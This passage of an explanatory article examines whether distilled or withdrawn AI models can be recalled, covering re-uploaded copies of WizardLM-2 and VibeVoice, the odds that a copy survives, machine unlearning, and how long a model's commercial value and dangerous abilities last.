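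Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC eight days later, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Public pressure can therefore lead to deletion without an order, but in this case it took 12 years. The Next Web notes that nobody knows whether other models derived from Clarifai's still exist.

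### What happened when Microsoft withdrew its models

In April 2024, Microsoft's WizardLM team released a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority reports that the researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

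The hosting company OctoAI had also started offering WizardLM-2 to its customers. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the open-weight model Microsoft had fine-tuned, because it planned to keep changing the model behind that name. Someone searching for copies of WizardLM-2 by name could easily have missed this one.

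People had little reason to delete WizardLM-2, since Microsoft had skipped a test rather than found a danger. The company had a more serious reason to withdraw a model in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, which can generate 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code because people had used the model in ways it had not intended, according to the project's page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The page still links to the weights of a smaller version. Microsoft took down the larger one, but a user had already copied it, and the copy is available in *vibevoice-models*, a collection on Hugging Face. The model's MIT licence allows anyone to share it.

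Even near-perfect cooperation might not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked (invented numbers). The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and whoever has it can upload it again. Large sites would probably obey a court order, which would make the model harder to find. That could stop casual users but not someone determined to get it.

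Descendants also keep working after their parent disappears, as those of the deleted Stable Diffusion version mentioned earlier did. Most have their own full set of weights, and an adapter, which needs its parent to run, can use any surviving copy.

### Switching off the teacher

A provider can change or retire its own model, but this has no effect on existing students, because they run without the teacher. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but copies of Alpaca, which was trained on its outputs, still work, just as they did after Stanford closed its Alpaca demo. Fixing a flaw in the teacher also doesn't remove it from students that have already learned it.

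Cutting off access to the teacher stops anything that still depends on it. If Moonshot was passing its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, those customers would have stopped getting Claude's answers as soon as Anthropic blocked the accounts. A developer that uses the teacher to grade its student's attempts would have to find another grader.

### Could the student be made to forget?

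Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of certain training data without destroying the model. The cleanest method is to train again without that data. For a distilled model, this can take fairly little compute if the developer saved a copy from just before the distillation. Restarting from that copy preserves the compute-intensive pre-training, but the developer has to repeat any reinforcement learning that came after the distillation. If the teacher's text was already in the pre-training data, the developer has to start from the beginning.

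Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple version trains it to minimise

loss = L_keep − λ L_forget

L_keep is the model's loss on examples of what it should still do well, L_forget is its loss on the material it should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at that material. Developers have to limit the L_forget term, or it can grow until the model is useless.

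The method is easier to apply to a narrow subject than to what a student gains from distillation. If a student learned from its teacher to check a file before editing it, that habit affects all its programming, including work it learned from other sources. Training the student to do badly on the teacher's examples would conflict with training it to do well on everyone else's. The method may also only suppress the ability, in which case a little more fine-tuning can restore it.

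Both approaches change the model's weights, so only someone who has the weights can use either approach. Anthropic, for example, can't remove anything from a model on Alibaba's servers. If Alibaba has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. A provider would also struggle to check whether what the student learned from its model had been removed, because a student that still codes well may have learned to do so from its developer's own data.

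### How quickly a student loses its value

The provider may not need the student destroyed, because a student reflects only what its developer had collected by a certain date. The imitation models of 2023 were obsolete within months. If the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, an unchanged Kimi K3, which started 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, would be 19 points behind the best score a year later. Few customers would pay much for it if better models cost about the same.

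Deletion orders are slow. Alipay began receiving the data for its model in 2018, and South Korea did not order the model destroyed until 2025. A distilled model would probably have little commercial value left by the time such an order arrived.

Even after a distilled model falls behind newer ones, its developer keeps the customers and revenue it brought in while it was competitive. The developer can also train it further or use it to generate training data for the next model, so part of the original gain can outlast the distilled model. And the old model can still do work that doesn't need a newer one, such as sorting emails.

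### Dangerous abilities can last longer

An old model loses commercial value as better models are released. Its danger depends on how capable it is relative to the defences against it, so newer models make it less dangerous only if someone uses them to improve those defences.

An old student model can become less effective at cyberattacks fairly quickly if software companies use better models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. But many organisations install fixes late, and some old equipment never gets them. Years from now, a real network with no active defenders would be just as exposed to K3 as the simulated network K3 broke into in the British and American tests.

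Biological threats could last longer. If a student model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, as Anthropic warns, that help would remain useful even after better models were released, until there were adequate vaccines, treatments or controls on materials. People who have the weights can also make an old model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools.

Deleting an old student model would probably achieve little if attackers can move to newer open-weight models that are just as good at the dangerous task and just as easy to strip of their safeguards. But if the better models are available only through monitored services, the old student may remain an attacker's best option for years.
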